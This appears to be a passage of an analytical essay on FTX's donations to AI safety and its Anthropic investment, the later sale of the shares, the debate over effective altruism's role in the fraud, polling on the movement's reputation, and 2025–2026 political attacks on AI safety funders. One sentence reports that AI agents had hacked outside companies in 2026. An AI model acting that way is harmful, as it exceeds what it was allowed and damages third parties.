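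According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a digest of the Times's reporting, FTX had given or promised the money to more than 70 organisations, but $500 million, about 94% of the total, went to the AI company Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. Spread over the organisations other than Anthropic, $30 million is little more than $400,000 each. Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism together also received about $30 million.

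The $500 million bought shares in Anthropic. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, Kahn (2022) reported in mid-November that Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million funding round for the company. Kahn described Anthropic as a laboratory, formed mostly by people who had left OpenAI, that wanted both to build powerful AI models and to work out how to stop them running amok. Anthropic's investors could therefore hope to make AI safer and to make money, and nobody outside the company could say how much of their investment paid for safety research.

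Unlike an investor, a donor who gives a grant to a university or nonprofit pays for research and owns nothing afterwards. The Times added Bankman-Fried's grants to his investment in Anthropic, which made him look like a donor of half a billion dollars to AI safety, when his gifts to the field were about a seventeenth of that. The paper listed Anthropic's share separately, but the summary under the headline described the whole sum as money spent fighting AI's dangers.

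Kahn's column had a milder version of the same problem. It said that the $160 million in Future Fund pledges included "a lot of research into A.I. Safety". By mid-2022, AI accounted for 76 of the fund's 262 grants and investments but only about $20 million, less than the fund had put into preventing and surviving biological catastrophes. Kahn was more useful on what might happen next. Effective altruism had supplied AI safety with donors and recruits, and the field could lose both if the movement was discredited. Some researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that existing systems cause, would have been content with that because they thought the money should go to present problems.

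### What became of the shares and the grants

Anthropic could keep the $500 million it had received from FTX, but charities risked losing their grants. Anthropic had given FTX shares in exchange for the money, and the bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's property to pay its creditors, could sell those shares. The charities had given FTX nothing the estate could sell. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it failed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Several grantees told the Times anonymously that they feared such a clawback.

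*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* warned that "much of that money may have to be returned". This was unlikely from the start for the $500 million. The main risk was to the other 6%, most of which was held by the organisations least able to repay it.

In February 2024, the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the Anthropic shares. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported from the motion that Clifton Bay, an FTX subsidiary, had paid the $500 million in October 2021. Anthropic had since issued new shares to other investors, which reduced FTX's stake to 7.84%. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) estimated that the stake could fetch well over $2 billion, and gave it as one reason FTX's lawyers now thought full repayment was achievable. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* put the likely price at somewhat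 more than $1 billion.

The lower estimate was closer. *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million* (Sigalos, 2024) reported that the estate agreed in March 2024 to sell most of the shares, the bulk of them to the United Arab Emirates. It later sold the last 15 million shares at $30 each, for $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The creditors missed most of the gain, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of well over $1 trillion. Still, an estate that owes people money should generally not hold a technology stock for them.

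The FTX estate looked into recovering $6.5 million that Bankman-Fried had given to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*. That was more than a fifth of the total the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The Alignment Research Center disclosed its own grant in a public statement, *Funding from FTX*.

The Times was right that the collapse had disrupted AI safety research, but the disruption had little to do with the large number in the summary, because Anthropic already had its money. The collapse mainly hurt small organisations and individual researchers, who lost grants they were expecting or had to worry about grants they had already spent.

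### Did the philosophy encourage the fraud?

Kulish did not blame effective altruism for what happened at FTX, and some effective altruists thought the article fair for that reason. One wrote on the movement's forum that fraud reflects on the character of the person who commits it, whatever moral philosophy they profess. Another reader on the forum thought the conflicts of interest were the most damaging part.

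The sharpest criticism in Kulish's article came from someone outside the movement, Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute. He said that young donors with enormous fortunes gain legitimacy from giving, and that the people around them have every incentive to let them make the decisions "as long as the money is flowing". This criticism was not really about the movement's ideas, since it would apply to a museum or a university as much as to a longtermist fund.

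A later Times article on Bankman-Fried's first job had a less careful headline, which said that "Effective Altruism" had led him to a little-known Wall Street firm, Jane Street. The philosopher Richard Chappell observed that the article said little about effective altruism, yet many readers' comments were hostile to the philosophy and misunderstood it. He added a comment linking to an explanation. The headline was accurate in a narrow sense, since Bankman-Fried said he went into finance to earn to give, but it encouraged readers to judge a philosophy that the article hardly explained.

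MacAskill's defence was that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement. He cited passages in which he and Toby Ord had warned readers against doing harm now for the sake of later good. Kahn noticed a weakness in these passages, where MacAskill and Ord had argued partly on utilitarian grounds that bad publicity would hurt the cause more than the wrongdoing helped it. That argument depends on the chance of exposure, so a person who expects to get away with it can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Judge Kaplan concluded at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had gambled in this way. But publicity was only part of MacAskill and Ord's case, and if Bankman-Fried ignored their warning, that is poor evidence that it caused his fraud.

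Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and another of the movement's main donors, criticised it more strongly than MacAskill did. Kulish quoted a tweet in which Moskovitz wondered how to repair "the damage Sam did". Kahn quoted a harsher one, in which Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that both were bad. On the forum, a critic connected the question to AI, arguing that if people believe AI safety research is desperately urgent and that they must take extraordinary personal responsibility for it, some may take extreme risks to pay for it. The critic offered this as a plausible story and had no inside knowledge of FTX.

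A former Alameda employee who did have such knowledge disagreed. Writing under the resignation statement, the employee recalled Bankman-Fried's "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" and his tendency to think that the ends justified the means. But the employee did not think effective altruism had made him that way, and suspected he had always cared more about power than about doing good. The employee had clashed badly with him and told readers to give this guess about his motives hardly any weight. The description of his conduct deserves more weight, because it came from direct experience and the trial later confirmed it.

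The movement is more open to criticism over what its leaders knew. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later broke with the movement, wrote in the same discussion that many of Alameda's first employees had left together in 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. According to Vaughan, they complained that the firm took reckless risks and failed to keep investors' money separate from its own. He believed that many leaders of effective altruism, including some members of the Future Fund, had heard about this.

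Vaughan's account was secondhand, and one person who had left Alameda at the time called parts of it inaccurate. The employee who had clashed with Bankman-Fried thought the account of the departures was overstated but not fundamentally wrong. Kulish's article did not mention the dispute. This was its most serious omission, because a quarrel over how Alameda handled money is much more relevant to the movement's responsibility than anything MacAskill said over lunch.

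None of this means that anyone at the Future Fund knew about the theft of customers' deposits, and Vaughan said he was not claiming that. As The New Yorker wrote, the movement's leaders could not have known that FTX would collapse, but they had "every incentive to ignore warnings". The remark introduced an essay by Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blog post *Sam Bankman-Fried effective altruism* (2022) reproduced in part.

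At least one organisation resisted that incentive. The Future Fund had offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on poverty, disease and other global problems. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the money down after due diligence and other checks, but he did not say what they had found.

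## What the public came to think of effective altruism and AI safety funders

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism when FTX collapsed, and few have heard of it since, so polls of the general public show little damage to the movement's reputation. Surveys of its own members show a good deal. None of these polls or surveys can separate the effect of the Times's reporting from the effect of the fraud. But since late 2025, opponents of AI regulation have used Bankman-Fried's name against AI safety funders, so his link to them matters more in politics than the polls suggest.

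### Polls of the public

Most of the polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works for charities and funders, sometimes together with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This gives it an interest in the results, but its methods are strict. Its paper *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. About 19% claimed to have heard of the movement, but after checking whether they could explain it, the researchers put the true figure at 2.6%. When YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, Rethink Priorities rejected the number as far too high, even though it flattered the movement.

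In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), Ben West, then the interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, compiled polls from before and after the collapse. About 99% of the people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to the movement were still positive, perhaps more so than before. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower, a very large gap, though the estimate was highly uncertain. West concluded that the collapse had not changed overall sentiment much.

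West also included a survey of university students from November 2022 to February 2023, the winter of FTX's collapse. Its questions covered what students thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Most had never heard of it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, organisers of university groups rated their worry about how other students saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

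The student survey is a weak test. It asked what effective altruism meant and where students had first heard of it. A commenter on West's post pointed out that students who thought less of the movement because of FTX might well not say so in answer to those questions, and suggested asking whether they had any concerns about it. The survey also took place months before Bankman-Fried's trial, which brought another round of publicity.

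Rethink Priorities later began *Pulse*, a recurring survey of American adults. In the first wave, 4,890 people answered between July and September 2024. They picked the terms they had heard of from a list that included an invented one, "Globally Neutral Advocacy". About 8% picked the invented term, and 12% picked effective altruism. People who thought they understood effective altruism then had to explain it in their own words. From these explanations, the researchers estimated that 1–2% of adults had really heard of it.

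Nine respondents alluded to FTX in their explanations. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of the respondents who did. But the researchers counted a reference to the scandal as proof of real awareness, so they put people who knew nothing else about effective altruism in the best-informed group. *Pulse 2024*, a version of the results for the movement's forum, reported that 51% of that group were positive and 38% negative. The researchers also noted that some of the nine might have already disliked the movement and used FTX as a convenient example.

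Rethink Priorities ran the second wave between February and April 2025, with about 5,600 adults. As in the first wave, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but an estimated 1–2% actually had. Of those, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Among the best informed, people who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who had not. This matches the earlier finding that people who know about both think worse of the movement. But 1–2% of 5,600 is only about a hundred people, and those who follow financial scandals may differ from others in other ways.

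Bankman-Fried was much better known than effective altruism. About 20% of adults said they had heard of him and 16% had heard of FTX, both slightly lower than in 2024. Even if everyone who knew of effective altruism also knew of him, roughly nine in ten of the people who recognised his name had no real knowledge of the movement he gave to. Most of them saw him as a crypto swindler and did not connect him with the philosophy.

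The researchers also described effective altruism to people who had not heard of it, mentioning charity evaluation, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. In 2025, 57% liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, and the largest drop was among Republicans. FTX probably does not explain the decline, because these people had not heard of the movement and fewer Americans now remembered the company.

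None of these surveys asked specifically about the FTX Future Fund or AI safety funders. The closest question was in the 2024 wave, when Rethink Priorities asked roughly 60% of its respondents how strongly they supported or opposed donations to various causes. Support for reducing the risks of AI was well below support for cancer research and slightly below support for farm animal welfare, with little difference between the parties. The question measured views of the cause, and people might feel quite differently about the billionaires funding it. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a third wave, which would be useful because the first two predate the political attacks on those billionaires.

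### Members, donors and policymakers

In December 2022 the annual survey of effective altruists included extra questions about the FTX crisis, and 1,312 people answered them. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that respondents' average satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. It also found that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles. People who favoured longtermist causes were less troubled than those who favoured causes such as global poverty.

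The researchers called the fall in satisfaction small. Several readers of West's summary disagreed, and they had the better argument. One observed that members who would score the community at 3 out of 10 have usually left and don't answer its surveys, so real scores range only from about 7 to 9.5, and half a point is a large part of that range. Another found that, of the 951 people who had given scores for both dates, 43% gave a lower score for the later date and 4% gave a higher one.

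These numbers are less reliable because they depend on people's memories. A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, in *Updates on community health survey results*, asked 398 members how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. Those matched to the earlier survey remembered a score of 6.9 but had given 7.4. People may have misremembered their feelings before the collapse just as badly. Still, the annual survey had opened before FTX failed, and the scores people gave at the time also fell afterward.

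The follow-up ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and found that satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 a year earlier to 6.77. About 31% of respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted the movement's ideas or projects. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% said FTX was a very important reason, fewer than cited the choice of causes or the leadership. Moss suggested in the discussion that FTX had also contributed to the other complaints, because members who used to defer to their leaders no longer assumed those leaders knew what they were doing.

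In October 2023 another effective altruist, unconvinced by West's conclusion, collected figures on what people were doing. The movement's newsletter had gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month afterwards. New pledges made through the charity Giving What We Can to donate a tenth of one's income fell by about 70%. The number of people donating each month through EA Funds, which pools gifts for the movement's causes, was at its lowest since November 2020. The most common Google searches related to effective altruism now included "effective altruism cult" and "caroline ellison".

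A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on the movement's ideas, replied that the organization's own figures had held up fairly well and that many of the others had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022. Some of them had, but the newsletter began to shrink after years of steady growth. Public interest in the dangers of AI also rose sharply in 2023, so a movement that had worried about them for a decade might have expected to grow.

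The decline was real, but disgust at Bankman-Fried was probably only one cause. His foundation had also been paying to build the movement, and some of the outreach that brings in subscribers and donors stopped when that money disappeared. The movement had other scandals in the same months. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

Evidence on large donors is thinner. West relayed anecdotes from fundraisers that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding efforts to build the movement, while a few others were giving more to fill the gap. Fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. If that is right, a donor who cared about AI safety could keep funding it without funding effective altruism.

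The only evidence about policymakers was hearsay. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, and found this plausible, but guessed that they overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. A commenter asked about AI researchers, academics and the technology industry around San Francisco, but West knew of no plans to survey them.

The public polls and the members' surveys are compatible because so few people know of the movement. If only 2% of adults have heard of effective altruism, a national poll would move by no more than two points even if all of them turned against it. But that 2% includes nearly everyone who might work for the movement, give it money or write about it, so a scandal can seriously damage its reputation among them without the rest of the country noticing.

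Rethink Priorities asked people whether they had heard of FTX but not where they had heard of it, so its results don't show how much of that harm came from the Times's coverage. The fraud would have hurt the movement's reputation even if the Times had not covered it. To measure the paper's share, a researcher could show its articles to a random half of a sample and then ask both halves about the movement, or follow similar people who did and did not read the paper.

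### Bankman-Fried in the fight over AI regulation

Politicians took up the connection three years after the collapse. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans had been taught to distrust AI. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, including Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development.

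According to Weiss-Blatt, Bankman-Fried was one of several donors who together had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation, was by far the largest. The money the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety would be at most 3% of the total, so Bankman-Fried counts as a leading funder only if one includes his investment in Anthropic.

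Sacks argued that the money had worked, citing polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to show what American donors achieved. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the extinction that worried the billionaires. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) weakens this reply by citing a later Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Adelstein argued more convincingly that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it.

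The Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of several AI firms had called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department responded with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The article mentioned Bankman-Fried in a single sentence, which described him as the movement's standard-bearer until his conviction damaged its reputation.

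Conservative commentators put more emphasis on Bankman-Fried. Strom (2026) argued in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the site HotAir, that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round Bankman-Fried led, and that the groups now calling for AI regulation were "a clan" of old associates. He also compared Bankman-Fried's lobbying for cryptocurrency rules with the AI companies' lobbying today. The funding is documented, but FTX's estate has since sold the shares, and the identity of a company's past investors is weak evidence about whether its warnings are true. The lobbying comparison is fairer because firms do often ask for rules that suit them, but it would apply equally to a company with no link to FTX.

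A memo that circulated in the White House that month used Bankman-Fried more loosely, mentioning him only to make effective altruism look bad and not connecting him to the ideas criticized in the memo, such as rights for digital minds. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that an outside political adviser to Trump had written the memo. It claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the movement's network.

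This hostility extends beyond the right. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the philosophy because it justified hoarding wealth. Conservatives and the left both bring up FTX, though conservatives accuse effective altruists of wanting to restrain the technology industry and the left accuses them of serving it.

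The campaign probably hasn't reassured anyone about AI. Nolan and Forlini thought public fear had grown since it began. One poll can't establish that, and the hacking incidents would be an obvious cause of any increase, but there is no sign that fear has fallen.

### Anthropic's money and the movement's reply

Critics have also written about what Anthropic's employees will do with their wealth. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated before the company went public that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had ever donated. Anthropic's valuation has since risen a great deal. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) put the potential giving from AI companies at well over $100 billion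 and warned that the money would flow into a movement "that asks Americans to care less about America".

How much of this will go to effective altruist causes is uncertain, partly because Anthropic's leaders disown the label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropies and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. Effective altruists were among those who objected, and a post on their forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, criticised the company for playing down its ties to the movement. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) said that scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's, had led many effective altruists to renounce the name. In the survey of members, nearly a third had indeed stopped using it while carrying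 on with the work. Dropping the name may have been prudent in 2023, but it makes it hard to tell whether people who disown the label are sincere or being tactical.

The movement's leaders have chosen to talk more. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand and that it could explain them better. In the interview, published by eNCA as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that global health had for years received much more money than AI. He also said the movement was growing again after several difficult years, citing attendance at its October conference in New York. Attendance at one conference is weak evidence, and Robinson has an incentive to sound optimistic in public. But Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo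 Back Thanks to AI* describes a Financial Times article that also found a recovery and credited it to investments in AI.

The Times covered Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 with live updates from several finance reporters. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) poked fun at the reporters for following the share price up and down. Shultz was concerned instead that the sale had turned people who were effective altruists, or close to it, into billionaires and multimillionaires.

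In 2022 critics complained that the Times was too kind to Bankman-Fried, a rich donor. Since then, opponents of effective altruism have also targeted the paper. In May 2026 the New York Post investigation *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* accused the Times columnist Ezra Klein of having longstanding ties to the movement and its billionaires, and of using his column to solicit donations for it. Many columnists ask their readers to give to charity, so this is poor evidence that a movement has planted anyone in a newsroom.

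The Times's reporting on FTX plays little visible part in this. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt, and Strom reproduced a post on X about the Anthropic funding round. Fortune had reported the connection first, so neither of them needed the Times for it.
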